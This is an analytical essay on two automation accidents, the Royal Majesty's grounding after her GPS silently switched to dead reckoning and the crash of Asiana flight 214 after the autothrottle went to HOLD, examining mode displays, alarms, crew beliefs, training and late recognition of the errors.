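Version 1.5 of the standard had a sentence, GDP, for dead-reckoned positions, which weakens the case against the standard. The NTSB report mentions GDP but concludes that the standard gave receivers no standardized way to communicate that they were in a dead-reckoning mode. This is true of the SYS codes, but Raytheon could apparently have used GDP to label the positions as dead-reckoned. If the receiver had sent its positions only in GDP sentences, the NACOS 25, which read a different sentence, would presumably have treated them as missing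 and warned the officers.

### Two estimates from the same instruments

The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and compared it with the receiver's, regardless of how the receiver labeled its data. If the two were close enough, the autopilot accepted the receiver's position, corrected its steering if necessary, and started its next estimate from there. If they were too far apart, it sounded the position-fix alarm and showed a warning on its displays. The crew could set the allowed difference anywhere from 10 to 990 meters, and on this voyage it was 200.

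A little notation shows why the alarm stayed silent. Let X be the last position the autopilot accepted. Let D be the ship's movement since then according to the gyrocompass and speed log, and W the movement from wind and current that those instruments miss. The autopilot's own estimate is always:

A = X + D

It sounds the alarm if the receiver's position, R, is more than 200 meters from A. With satellites (and ignoring small GPS errors), the receiver measures the ship's full movement:

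R = X + D + W, so R − A = W

In dead reckoning, the receiver used the same gyrocompass and speed log as the autopilot:

R = X + D, so R − A = 0

The ship still drifted, but neither position included the drift any longer. The two positions agreed almost perfectly however far the ship drifted, so even the 10-meter limit would not have set off the alarm. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* likens the check to comparing a position with its twin.

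Separate instruments might not have helped much, because the autopilot restarted its estimate from every position it accepted. The ship was drifting at about half a knot. At that rate, a gap of 200 meters, the alarm's limit, takes about 13 minutes to open, and the autopilot would have closed it each time it accepted a new position. The alarm could have sounded only if those positions were more than 13 minutes apart. It was better suited to sudden errors. If the receiver had frozen while the ship was making 19 knots, the ship would have been 200 meters from the displayed position in about 20 seconds.

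The crew knew the alarm from "chopping", when a partly blocked signal made the GPS position jump and usually set the alarm off. When the cable failed, the receiver instead continued by dead reckoning from an accurate position, without a jump, so losing the satellites completely caused less visible disturbance than losing them in part.

A second alarm was supposed to warn the officers if the ship left her track. It would sound if the position reported by the receiver was more than 200 meters from the programmed line. But the autopilot was steering to keep that same reported position on the line, so this alarm stayed silent too.

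Loran-C could have exposed the error. The NACOS 25 was already receiving Loran-C positions, but it could not compare them with the GPS positions or show the officers both at once. After the grounding, the Loran-C receiver correctly showed where the ship was. Even if its position had been a mile off near Bermuda, a drift of half a knot would have made the two receivers' positions clearly different by the evening of June 9, a day before the grounding.

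*A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident* (Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues, 2003) maps the accident as a graph of causes. They took a list of facts from the NTSB report and, for each pair, asked whether one would have happened without the other. In their graph, the autopilot's failure to recognize the receiver's new mode and the position-fix alarm's failure to sound are separate causes. Reading the status bits would have revealed the mode without any change to the alarm. Even if the bits had gone unread, an alarm with an independent source of position would have revealed the error.

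The NTSB called the broken connection and the autopilot's failure to respond a single-point, "silent" failure, and elsewhere referred to "single-point catastrophic failures". *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge* objects that no single failure could have produced the outcome, because accidents need several factors that are only sufficient together. The objection is right about the grounding, and the NTSB's own statement of probable cause lists several factors. But "single-point failure" describes the navigation system fairly well. One broken connection was enough to leave the autopilot without measured positions or an alarm, though the design decisions behind that dated from years earlier.

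### Half a knot of drift

The ship went 17 nautical miles off her track in the 33.2 hours between the lasting loss of satellite positions and the grounding:

17 ÷ 33.2 ≈ 0.51 knots

Two observations from the last evening suggest that the drift was fairly steady. At about 19:20 the ship passed what was probably a buoy 15 miles from the one the chief officer expected, when she was 15.4 miles off track by calculation. At about 20:45 radio calls from fishing boats suggest she was some 16 miles west of her lane, compared with a calculated 16.1 miles.

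The Royal Majesty averaged about 19 knots until noon on June 10 and just under 14 after that, so it travelled roughly 580 miles after the satellite positions stopped. A sideways error of 17 miles over that distance corresponds to an angle of about 1.7°.

Wind accounts for much of the drift. The bridge log shows an average wind of 15.9 knots from the east-northeast over the 24 hours to 21:00 on June 10. The NTSB estimated that such a wind could create a current of 0.32 knots toward the west-southwest. Over 33.2 hours, that current would carry the ship about 10.6 miles, which leaves 6.4 miles of drift, an average of 0.19 knots, to explain.

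The NTSB attributed some further drift to the wind pushing on the ship's tall superstructure, but did not estimate how much. Tides, ocean currents, and compass and steering errors, which Degani also mentions, may account for part of the remaining 6.4 miles. Currents around Nantucket Shoals can reach 3 to 5 knots. The wind averaged about twice the 8 knots that Professional Mariner gives for the whole passage, which was only the reading at noon on June 10.

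The ship was heading 336°, roughly north-northwest, so an east-northeast wind struck her almost squarely on the side. It pushed her off her track but had little effect on her progress along it, so she reached each stage of the voyage at about the expected time, but farther west.

Professional Mariner estimates that the GPS and Loran-C readings eventually differed by about 25 minutes of longitude but never by more than about 5 minutes of latitude (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). The estimate is somewhat high, because 25 minutes of longitude at that latitude is about 19 miles and the ship's error was 17. But it shows that the error was mostly to the west, so someone who compared only the latitudes would have seen much less of it.

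If the autopilot had had satellite positions, it would have steered the ship a little under 2° into the wind to keep her on her track. The crew could hardly have noticed from the heading alone that this correction was missing, because the heading varied by 1° to 3° anyway, according to the ship's logs.

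## Why did neither crew know which mode was active?

The officers could hardly have told from the ship's heading that the autopilot had stopped correcting for the wind, but the GPS receiver's screen showed the reason. It displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" for the last 33 hours of the voyage. On flight 214, the pilots' main displays showed the word HOLD for 72 seconds, from when the thrust levers reached idle until just after the pilot monitoring pushed them forward. Both crews were using these displays, but nobody in either crew recalled seeing the indications in time.

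The mode indications were weak, especially on the ship. Both crews also held beliefs about their equipment that gave them little reason to look for a mode change, and their experience until then had supported those beliefs.

### What the displays showed

| | Flight 214 | Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | HOLD, in place of THR | SOL and DR |
| Location | Both pilots' main displays | One small screen in the chart room |
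| Signal at the moment of change | A green box around the word for 10 seconds | Chirps lasting 1 second in all |
| Time on display before anyone took over | 72 seconds | More than 33 hours |
| People who missed it | Three pilots | Three watch officers and the master |

The 777's indication was much easier to see, but the pilots were very busy while the green box was displayed. NTSB extracts from the cockpit recording, reproduced by Albright, show what they were doing for most of those 10 seconds. Three seconds after the change to HOLD, the pilot monitoring said "speed". The pilot flying answered with the target, 137 knots, and the selected speed changed two seconds later. He then called for the flight director to be turned off, and the switch moved just as the box was due to disappear. The pilots were discussing the speed they wanted while the display showed that the autothrottle was not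 controlling it.

Asiana's procedures called for pilots to announce their mode selections, so that both would know of a change without having to look for it. This had worked earlier in the descent, when the pilot flying announced FLCH SPD and the pilot monitoring read out HOLD, and again when the pilot monitoring called out vertical speed mode a second after it engaged. Lacagnina's statement that the pilot flying had announced none of his mode changes is therefore too strong for the flight as a whole. The NTSB says the crew did not follow the callout procedures "consistently", and the important omission came at 11:26:25, when nobody announced the return to FLCH SPD.

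Bramble, the NTSB investigator, linked that silence to the fact that this was a training flight. According to AeroSafety World, he said the instructor was initiating more actions than a pilot monitoring normally would, while the trainee was more deferential than a pilot flying normally is. This blurring of roles disrupted the routine of selecting a mode and calling it out. Bramble thought a callout could have drawn attention to the selection of FLCH SPD.

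It might have helped the instructor, who had 3,208 hours on the 777 and was moving the flap lever when the mode changed. It is less clear whether the pilot flying would have benefited. He had answered "check" to the word "hold" seven minutes earlier, when the mode was harmless. At 11:26:33, "hold" would have been a warning only to someone who knew that disconnecting the autopilot had changed what the word implied.

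On the ship, the letters were much harder to see from where the officers normally worked. The receiver's liquid crystal screen was 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide, and the NTSB described the letters on it as very small. The central console, where an officer could sit for most of a watch, did not show which mode was active, and its position display switched from satellite positions to dead-reckoned ones without perceptible change.

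But the officers left the console every hour to plot the ship's position on the chart, using coordinates they read from the receiver. They also kept an hourly record of the ship's speed, calculated from the distances between the displayed positions. The record has 32 entries, from 15:00 on June 9 to 22:00 on June 10, so an officer presumably read the screen at least 32 times while it was also showing SOL and DR. Under the ship's watch schedule, each of the three officers came on duty three times during this period, counting the watch in which the signal failed and the one in which the ship grounded.

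All three officers testified that they had not seen the letters "DR", though their testimony indicated that they knew what the letters meant and had seen them on other occasions. The NTSB concluded that they had apparently read the coordinates without paying attention to the rest of the screen. This conclusion depends on the officers' own testimony, and an officer who had noticed "DR" and carried on would have had good reason not to admit it. Still, it is hard to see why all three would have knowingly plotted dead-reckoned positions as satellite ones for a day and a half.

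The crew noticed the letters immediately after the grounding, so they were legible to anyone who had a reason to check them. Chance is also a poor explanation for missing them so often. Suppose an officer had a one-in-ten chance of noticing them at each reading, regardless of what happened at the others. The probability of missing them all 32 times would be:

0.9³² ≈ 0.03

So either the chance of noticing the mode at each reading was far below one in ten, or the readings were not independent, and probably both were partly true. Someone who reads latitude and longitude from a screen every hour learns where the digits are and looks only there. The 32 misses were then largely one repeated habit, and plotting more often by the same method would have added little protection.

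### How often pilots miss mode changes

The NTSB found it "not surprising" that the crew of flight 214 missed the change to HOLD, because research had shown that pilots often miss changes on the flight mode annunciator, especially unexpected ones. Much of that research was done in simulators. In a 1994 experiment, Sarter and Woods designed a simulated flight around situations in which surveys and incident reports suggested that pilots lost track of their flight management system. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but harder events exposed gaps in their understanding that could matter when something unusual happened and time was short. A pilot's competence on routine flights was therefore poor evidence that they understood the automation.

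Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded where twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator (*Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, 2007). The scenario included several events designed to be difficult for someone using the automation. The pilots looked at basic flight information far more than at the mode indications. They frequently failed to verify modes they had selected themselves or to notice modes that changed automatically. In other cases they looked at the mode indication but did not work out what it implied for the airplane.

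That last result matters for flight 214 because a brighter or larger HOLD would not have corrected a wrong idea of what the mode did.

Studies like these can show that experienced pilots miss mode changes under conditions the experimenters chose, and that a crew need not be unusually careless to do so, but not why a particular crew missed a particular change. Pilots in a simulator know that someone is watching them, which may make them more attentive than usual, and they probably meet more awkward events in an hour than in weeks of airline flying. It is also hard to estimate how often a whole crew would miss a change from how often individual pilots do. If half of all pilots missed a certain change, three pilots acting independently would all miss it one time in eight. The three on flight 214 were not independent, because none of them heard a callout and the late approach was keeping both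 pilots at the controls busy. That makes it less remarkable than it first seems that all three missed the change.

There is some evidence from real flights, although it concerns a different problem, autothrottle disconnection. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch looked into two incidents in 2007 in which the autothrottle of a Boeing 737 disconnected during an approach and the airplane lost speed or height before the pilots recovered. According to Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle*, the branch surveyed data from more than 2,300 flights and found an autothrottle warning lasting more than 9 seconds in 2.5 percent of them, or nearly 60 flights. The investigators took this as a sign that the pilots had not noticed the warning, but some may have noticed it and been slow to cancel it. The figure is also a share of all flights, not of all warnings,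 so it isn't the probability that a pilot will miss one. Still, these were working airline crews who may have missed an actual warning, and HOLD on the 777 was only a routine mode indication.

Incident reports suggest a smaller problem. A review of incident and accident reports, quoted by the US research organization MITRE, identified lack of mode awareness as a factor in 6 percent of them, fewer than the reviewers had expected. Incorrect settings were a factor in 28 percent and improper use of systems in 15 percent. The low figure is hard to interpret because pilots who never discover that they were wrong about the mode have nothing to report. The categories also overlap. Flight 214 could reasonably count under any of the three, since the pilot flying appears to have selected FLCH SPD with the target altitude set above the aircraft, misunderstood how the system would respond, and then failed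 to notice which mode was active. The review linked lack of mode awareness to inexperience, inadequate knowledge of the aircraft's systems, and poor monitoring.

### What the pilot flying believed

In interviews after the accident, the pilot flying said that the autothrottle was "always working". Lacagnina reports that the pilot believed it would maintain the selected airspeed even if a pilot moved the thrust levers by hand in FLCH SPD mode. He told investigators he was "astonished" that it had not, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet.

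The NTSB found that the pilot flying Asiana 214 misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle divide the control of airspeed in FLCH SPD. He also did not know what happened when a pilot overrode the thrust levers and the autothrottle went to HOLD, and he thought the autothrottle's wake-up function would always guarantee a minimum safe speed. This last belief was particularly dangerous because even a pilot who suspected that the autothrottle had stopped holding the target speed could still expect it to engage before the airplane became too slow.

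These beliefs would also have affected where he looked. Bramble said that expectation drives a pilot's visual scan, and that the crew's belief in the autothrottle influenced how they divided their attention. A pilot who believes the autothrottle always works can reasonably treat its mode as a minor detail and check it later when he is short of time.

For most of the time that HOLD was displayed, the thrust levers also behaved as he would have expected. The airplane was faster than 137 knots for about 42 seconds after the change, so a working autothrottle would also have left the levers at or near idle for most of that time. After that, the difference was that the levers stayed still when a working autothrottle would have moved them. Dekker (2009), in a human-factors report on the crash of a Boeing 737 near Amsterdam that year, discusses this kind of problem as noticing a "non-event". To notice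 one, a person must have an idea of what should be happening and when.

The pilot flying gave his account after the crash, when he knew what the autothrottle had done and had an interest in explaining himself. But investigators also found similar misunderstandings when they interviewed other Asiana pilots and instructors. NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt said that pilots of other 777s and 787s had misunderstood the interaction too. Claims Journal reports that a pilot working for the Federal Aviation Administration was surprised when a 787 slowed in this way during a test flight in 2010.

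Informa Markets reports that 777 pilots with more experience had a name for the problem, the "FLCH Trap", but a pilot new to the airplane may not have heard of it.

### How ordinary flights supported the belief

The pilot flying had 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 of them were on 777 flights with passengers. He had been an Airbus A320 captain since 2007. He began training on the 777 in March 2013 and made his first airline flight in it on June 16, three weeks before the accident. He had flown eight legs and had used an instrument landing system on all of his earlier approaches during this stage of training.

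Asiana's pilots relied so heavily on automation that such flights were unlikely to expose his mistake. Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy* says that company policy allowed some manual flying but that pilots almost always kept the autopilot and autothrottle on. The airline's chief pilot told the NTSB's hearing that its pilots normally flew an approach by hand only below 1,000 feet. By then the airplane was at the right speed and had its flaps and landing gear in position.

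With the autopilot on in FLCH SPD, the speed stays near the selected value even when the autothrottle is in HOLD, so a pilot who sees HOLD can go on wrongly thinking that the autothrottle is controlling the speed. This had happened on flight 214 in the first part of the descent. To discover his error safely, the pilot would have needed to disconnect the autopilot in HOLD with plenty of height and watch the speed fall.

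Bramble cited a 2012 study to show that such gaps were not unique to this pilot. Sixty percent of the pilots in the study said they did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of the autoflight system until they had flown in regular airline service for about three months. They estimated that 42 percent of what they knew about the system came from that experience rather than from the classroom. By this standard, the pilot flying was still at a stage when most pilots were not fully comfortable with the system.

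But the study measured pilots' comfort rather than their knowledge. Three months of uneventful descents could make a pilot comfortable without correcting a false belief about HOLD, because those descents would look the same whether or not the belief was true. That also helps explain why Asiana pilots with far more time on the 777 shared some of his misunderstandings. His confidence in the autothrottle was the opposite of what one would expect from a beginner, based on the survey. He seems to have been uneasy about flying the approach, which he called "very stressful", while trusting the part of the system he had misunderstood.

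### Manuals and classes

The pilot flying could have learned about the exception from Boeing's manuals or Asiana's training, but the NTSB found the descriptions in both inadequate. According to AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, Sumwalt said more mildly that the documentation for 777 pilots "was not totally clear" and that the captain's training "may have misled him".

The manual mentioned that the wake-up function was unavailable in FLCH. But pilots needed a plain statement of the consequence, such as "After a manual override in FLCH SPD, with the autopilot off, nothing automatic will prevent the airplane from slowing to a stall." Few people would work that out from a manual unless they already suspected a problem.

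An Asiana ground instructor told investigators that he had warned his students, including the pilot flying, about the exceptions to automatic autothrottle engagement. He called the behavior an "anomaly" and argued that Boeing's operations manual should carry a more explicit warning. Roger Cox, Bramble's colleague on the investigation, said in AeroSafety World that Asiana had neither changed its own manuals nor asked Boeing about it.

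If the instructor remembered correctly, the pilot flying had heard the fact he later needed. This weakens the argument that nobody had told him, but it is consistent with his astonishment. A pilot can easily forget a spoken warning about an unusual case, given during months of classes on a new airplane, or remember it as an "exception" without connecting it to pulling back the levers on a rushed approach. The evidence does not establish whether he forgot the warning, never understood it, or missed it that day. In any of these cases, the airline had left important knowledge to one instructor's remarks instead of putting it in the material that every pilot used.

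### What chopping taught the officers

The Royal Majesty's officers had learned about GPS failures from episodes of "chopping", when the radar map jumped about and the position-fix alarm usually sounded. The navigator testified that the receiver also chirped and displayed SOL and DR during these episodes. The master said they generally lasted a few minutes.

The officers had learned by trial and error how to handle the alarm. If they acknowledged it while the autopilot was in NAV mode, the autopilot accepted the bad position and the map moved on the display. They therefore switched to COURSE mode before acknowledging the alarm, which let them keep using the map until the GPS recovered. This routine was sensible, but it began with the alarm, so an officer who followed it did not need to discover the fault by reading the receiver's screen.

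The Royal Majesty's officers told investigators that they could depend on the GPS except during chopping, which they could usually recognize by the jumping map and the alarm. During the voyage from Bermuda there was no sign of either, and they took this to mean that the receiver was working.

That inference was reasonable for the failures the officers knew. Suppose, for illustration, that chopping set off the alarm nine times out of ten. Silence would then cut the odds of chopping, relative to a healthy signal, to about a tenth. But when the antenna connection failed completely, the receiver and the autopilot were using the same heading and speed data, so the alarm could not sound. Silence was equally likely whether the receiver was healthy or had lost its satellites, so it wasn't evidence of either. The officers could not have learned this from chopping, however often it happened.

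The NTSB explained the crew's reliance on the alarm as "primary/backup inversion", an idea from a 1980 paper by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. A system may have a primary indication, which the operator is meant to monitor, and a backup alarm in case the operator misses it. If the alarm proves reliable, people may start waiting for it and stop checking the primary indication. The alarm is then the only protection, though its designers may never have intended it to work alone. On the Royal Majesty, the letters SOL and DR were the primary indication of the receiver's status, and the position-fix alarm was the backup.

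The NTSB gave another example, the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Romulus, Michigan. The crew tried to take off with the wing flaps and slats in the wrong position. They had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats.

The NTSB was cautious about applying the idea to the ship, saying only that the earlier failures "could have led" to the inversion. No officer seems to have described deciding to stop checking the screen, and one who had no habit of reading the status letters would have behaved the same way. Chopping gave the crew repeated chances to see SOL and DR beside a known fault, which might even have helped. But when those letters appeared during chopping, the alarm had usually announced the problem already, so the officers had little practice in using them to find a fault.

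Flight 214 shows a similar pattern, although the NTSB used the term only for the ship. Watching the airspeed was the primary protection against flying too slowly. The wake-up function was a backup, but the pilot flying believed it was always available. He had learned about the function but not its exceptions, whereas the ship's officers had seen an alarm work and assumed it covered every failure.

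### Learning the bridge by working on it

None of the Royal Majesty's officers had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge system, which brings the navigation instruments and controls together at one workstation. STN Atlas offered classroom and simulator courses on its equipment for an extra fee, and other organizations in Europe could also provide them. Majesty Cruise Line did not buy any of these courses, and no international rule required it to.

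The officers learned from each other instead. The master had read the manuals before he joined the ship in 1992, and then spent a month aboard with the master he was replacing. He and the chief officer both learned from the ship's first navigator. By 1995 a different navigator, who had joined the previous August, was responsible for training new officers. Of the officers aboard when the ship grounded, only the chief officer had been in the crew that received the manufacturer's introduction during sea trials.

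The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, had joined on May 1, less than six weeks earlier. He trained for two weeks with the navigator and one with the chief officer, then began standing watches alone. Those three weeks also had to cover fire and boat drills, maintenance and his other duties. The training had no curriculum, checklist or exam.

The NTSB particularly objected that he had learned the system in routine conditions and probably had little experience of malfunctions. On-the-job training can include a fault only if it occurs during the training or a colleague remembers to describe it. The familiar fault on this ship was chopping, which had become much less frequent after the company moved the antenna in February, so a newcomer would have had fewer chances to see even that.

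The NTSB said the officers understood the letters SOL and DR, but it also cited their lack of knowledge about the receiver's dead-reckoning capability as evidence that they were not fully proficient. These findings are compatible because an officer could know that DR stood for dead reckoning without knowing that the receiver would go on producing believable positions for hours, or that the autopilot would steer by them as if they came from satellites. The NTSB also thought it likely that the officers did not know the position-fix alarm could fail to detect this.

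An STN Atlas course probably would not have taught the officers about that failure. The company's own designers had not expected a GPS receiver to send dead-reckoned positions under a GPS label, so its instructors probably had no reason to demonstrate it. The manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, but it suggested automating that oversight in the next stage of development. A course could still have taught the officers to read the receiver's status whenever they copied its coordinates. This required no knowledge of how the two machines exchanged data.

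## Why did the crews take over so late?

Neither crew was looking for trouble because both held false beliefs about their equipment. But both crews also saw or heard signs of trouble that did not come from the mode displays, for about half a minute on the airplane and about two hours on the ship.

### The last 77 seconds of flight 214

The autothrottle changed to HOLD at 11:26:33, and the airplane struck the seawall at 11:27:50. The cockpit voice recorder transcript in Gregor gives the time of each remark between these events to a tenth of a second.

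The crew was first concerned about height. At 11:26:44 the pilot monitoring said in Korean that the airplane was high, and the pilot flying steepened the descent. The pilots could judge their path by a row of four lights beside the runway. Two are white and two are red when an airplane is on the correct path, all four are white when it is much too high, and all four are red when it is much too low. At this point the pilots would have seen four white lights.

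The rate of descent rose to 1,500 feet per minute and then 1,800. Asiana's limit below 1,000 feet was 1,000 feet per minute. The observer, a relief first officer in the seat behind the pilots, called "sink rate, sir" at 11:26:59 and again at 11:27:05. Two seconds later someone apparently repeated the warning. Lacagnina attributes all three calls to the observer, although the last speaker is unidentified in the transcript. The observer told investigators that the two pilots responded, though slowly, and that the rate of descent came down.

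On Asiana 214, the "sink rate" calls got the pilot flying to slow the descent. With the engines at idle, he could do this only by raising the nose, which reduced the airspeed. The calls gave him no particular reason to check his thrust.

The crew still had no clearance to land. The pilot monitoring had called the tower at 11:25:56, and the transcript shows no reply. He called again within a second of the observer's first warning, and the clearance came at 11:27:07. At 11:27:15 an automatic voice announced 500 feet. The pilot flying asked for the landing checklist a second later, and the pilot monitoring said it was complete a second after that. At 11:27:20 he added, "on glide path, sir."

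Asiana required a go-around if the approach was not stable at 500 feet. The speed of 137 knots and the path looked right at that moment, but the descent was too fast, and the engines' low-pressure shafts were turning at 24 percent instead of about 56. According to the NTSB's presentation, there were no 500-foot callouts.

Pilots continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches to a landing, according to industry statistics in the NTSB report, which Lacagnina quotes. This makes the decision to continue at 500 feet easier to understand, and it also suggests that the rule gave much less protection in practice than intended.

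After the pilot flying answered "check" at 11:27:21, neither pilot spoke for 12 seconds. During this silence the airplane sank below its path, and the lights changed to three red and then four. The fourth turned red at 219 feet. Lacagnina gives the speed there as about 130 knots, but the recorded speeds suggest 122, because the airplane reached that height just before the automatic call of 200 feet. The remaining events took 18 seconds:

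| Time | Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:27:32.3 | 18.0 | Automatic voice calls 200 feet |
| 11:27:33.6 | 16.7 | Pilot monitoring says "it's low", and pilot flying raises the nose |
| 11:27:39.3 | 11.0 | Four chimes sound |
| 11:27:41.6 | 8.7 | Automatic voice calls 100 feet |
| 11:27:42.8 | 7.5 | Pilot monitoring says "speed" and then adds thrust |
| 11:27:46.4 | 3.9 | Stick shaker warns of a stall |
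| 11:27:47.8 | 2.5 | Pilot monitoring calls for a go-around |
| 11:27:49.5 | 0.8 | Pilot flying repeats "go around" |
| 11:27:50.3 | 0 | Impact |

The chimes were presumably the audible part of the low-speed warning. Lacagnina writes that the warning came at 120 knots, that the pilot monitoring said "speed" and thrust was added at 114, and that the stick shaker activated at 103. The NTSB's presentation gives 110 knots for the word "speed". If the airspeed fell evenly from 122 knots at 11:27:31 to 103 when the stick shaker activated, it was about 107 when the pilot monitoring spoke, which favors the NTSB's figure.

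The engines needed time to respond. When the stick shaker began, the airplane was 39 feet above the water with its nose 12° up, and the engines were only passing 50 percent, still less than they should have been producing at 500 feet. The airspeed had just begun to rise when the airplane hit.

The pilots' memories of these seconds differ from the recording. According to Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214*, the instructor remembered an automated voice warning "too low, too low", but the other two pilots did not. The transcript contains no such warning. The trainee remembered the instructor pushing the levers and calling for a go-around at the same moment, but on the recording the call comes five seconds after the word "speed".

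### The Royal Majesty's last evening

At about 16:45 on June 10, the master of the Royal Majesty asked about the BA buoy, which marked the southern entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The chief officer, who had the watch, expected to reach it in about two and a half hours. The master asked again when he visited the bridge at 17:30.

The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00, and that both times Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is very hard to reconcile with the ship's half-knot drift, which by then had carried her more than 14 miles west of her track. The Loran-C receiver was correct at the grounding. The NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier, and concluded that the officers were not deliberately checking one receiver against the other.

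At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target 7 miles away off the port bow. It appeared at the time, bearing and distance he expected for the BA buoy, and matched the buoy's position on the radar map. The target passed 1.5 miles to port at about 19:20. He could not see what it was because of glare from the setting sun, and he did not think he needed to.

It was probably the AR buoy, which marked a wreck. The coincidence was remarkably close. The AR buoy lay 15 miles from the BA buoy on a bearing of 248°. The ship was heading 336°, so drift straight across her track would have carried her on a bearing of 246°, and by 19:20 she had drifted about 15.4 miles. The ship and the buoy were therefore displaced by nearly the same distance in nearly the same direction:

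- from the BA buoy to the AR buoy: 15 miles at 248°;
- from the ship's supposed position to her actual one: about 15.4 miles at 246°.

The difference is only about 0.7 miles if all the drift was across the track, so the wrong buoy appeared almost exactly where the right one should have been. If the ship had drifted half as fast, the target would have been 7 or 8 miles out of place, and the chief officer would have had to explain the discrepancy.

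The master telephoned again at about 19:30. The chief officer told him that the ship had passed the BA buoy 10 minutes earlier and confirmed that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he had been unable to see it, and the master did not ask. He also did not tell the second officer, who took over the watch at 20:00, that he had assumed the radar echo was the buoy.

Shortly after taking over, the second officer reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. At about 20:30, the lookouts reported a yellow light. The buoys in the traffic lanes also flashed yellow, so the color alone might not have seemed wrong, although the GPS put the ship halfway between two of them. The lookouts then reported high red lights, which were more informative because they were on radio towers at the eastern end of Nantucket, about 30 miles from the lanes, and ships in the lanes could not normally see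 them.

At about 20:42 a fishing boat tried to call the Royal Majesty by radio. Its crew wanted to say that large cruise ships did not usually come there, but they said this only in Portuguese, to another boat. Their English calls gave only a position and did not sound urgent. Someone interrupted to ask them to change channels. The cruise line later said this was possibly the second officer, but the NTSB could not confirm it. The NTSB thought it was reasonable for the second officer not to answer the English calls, because the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he believed his ship was. The calls would therefore have seemed meant for another ship.

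The next buoy, BB, should have appeared at about 21:40, based on the time the ship had taken to cover half the distance. The second officer did not find it by eye or radar, although he had found the lane buoys by both methods on earlier trips. The master's standing orders required him to report this. Instead, the second officer told the master that he had seen the buoy, first when the master telephoned at about 21:45 and again when the master came to the bridge at 22:00. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy."

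The master left at about 22:10. A few minutes later the port lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The lookout said that the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing, and that the ship passed through that water. The lookouts also reported a flashing red light on the port bow that evening. The chart would have shown the second officer that the nearest such light marked Rose and Crown Shoal.

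At about 22:20 the ship veered to port, then sharply to starboard, and heeled. The second officer switched to manual steering. The master felt the ship heel and ran to the bridge, where he gave the wheel to a lookout, turned on the second radar and set its range to 12 miles. It showed Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He checked the ship's position in the chart room and ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded at 22:25 before the helmsman could respond.

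### Three confirmations from one receiver

The master had tried to supervise the voyage. He visited or telephoned the bridge two to four times in a typical watch, asked about both buoys, and required the officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour. That evening he relied on the plotted positions, the radar map and his officers' reports, and all three agreed.

All three also depended on the same GPS receiver. The officers copied its coordinates onto the chart, and the map used them too. The chief officer identified the BA buoy partly because GPS showed the ship on her track, and the second officer gave the same reason for reporting BB. If the GPS was wrong, all three confirmations would be wrong. Plotting by hand tests only whether a person has copied the numbers correctly, though it can look like an independent check because a person does the work.

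Flight 214's pilots had an independent and accurate airspeed indication in front of them, and nothing on the airplane was showing a false speed. They did not act on the correct information in time. Their failure needs a different explanation from that of the ship's master, who looked repeatedly but saw wrong information.

### The radar map and automation bias

The officers on the Royal Majesty also had correct information, from the lookouts. The NTSB concluded that the officers were instead "sailing the map display", and gave two reasons why the lookouts' information had so little influence. The map was by far the most prominent indication of position, and research on decision-making had found that people tend to give prominent cues too much weight when assessing a situation. The map also came from an automated system, and other research had found that automation can bias an operator's decisions.

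For the second claim, the NTSB cited a 1996 chapter by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. It also cited an earlier paper by them and a colleague on how a system's reliability could affect whether officers verified its output. The NTSB gave no error rates from either work, so it showed that the officers' behavior fits a known tendency, but not how much of it the tendency explains. The coincidence with the AR buoy would have misled many officers with no particular bias toward automation.

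The second officer's case for the map was weaker, because he had several signs against it. An illustration shows how he could have dismissed them all. Suppose he began the watch thinking it 1,000 times more likely that the ship was on her track than off it. Suppose also that the red lights, the missing buoy and the white water were each 20 times more likely if she was off it. The odds that she was on her track would then fall with each sign:

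1,000 to 1 → 50 to 1 → 2.5 to 1 → 1 to 8

An officer who combines the three signs will conclude that the ship is probably off her track. If he instead weighs each sign separately against the original odds of 1,000 to 1, he gets 50 to 1 every time and can decide three times that the map is probably right. The Royal Majesty officer's remark that the radar might have missed the buoy fits separate weighing, but he did not describe his reasoning in enough detail to be sure.

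He also had reason to check the map even if he thought it was right. Odds of 50 to 1 that it was right are still poor for a passenger ship near Nantucket Shoals. Switching the radar back to the 12-mile range would have shown the island, and the Loran-C receiver was a few steps away in the chart room. The NTSB concluded that the lights and the missing buoy should have made him use every available means to verify the ship's position.

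### Callouts, workload, fatigue and rank

On flight 214, the clearest verbal warning, "It's low", was ambiguous. Lacagnina says the pilot monitoring may have meant the airspeed or the height. The pilot flying apparently took it to mean height. He still believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so he pulled back on the control column, and the nose rose from 5° to 7.5°. This is a natural correction for being low if the engines are adding power, but they were at idle, so the airplane slowed further.

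*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) quotes Bramble, the NTSB investigator, as saying that the Asiana pilot also feared he would fail this stage of training, or that someone would report him to his supervisors, if the glidepath lights went from three reds to four. That gave him a strong reason to watch his height just when his speed was becoming dangerously low.

The control column gave the pilot flying less warning than it could have because he never trimmed the airplane after disconnecting the autopilot. Pilots normally trim an airplane by adjusting its tail until it holds a steady speed without any force on the column. If the airplane then slows down, the pilot has to pull to keep the nose up and can feel the change. The pilot flying was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at the approach speed. Bramble said that a few more pounds were harder to notice than a first pull of 5 or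 10 would have been. The pilot may not have trimmed because he had not needed to do so by hand on the Airbus A320.

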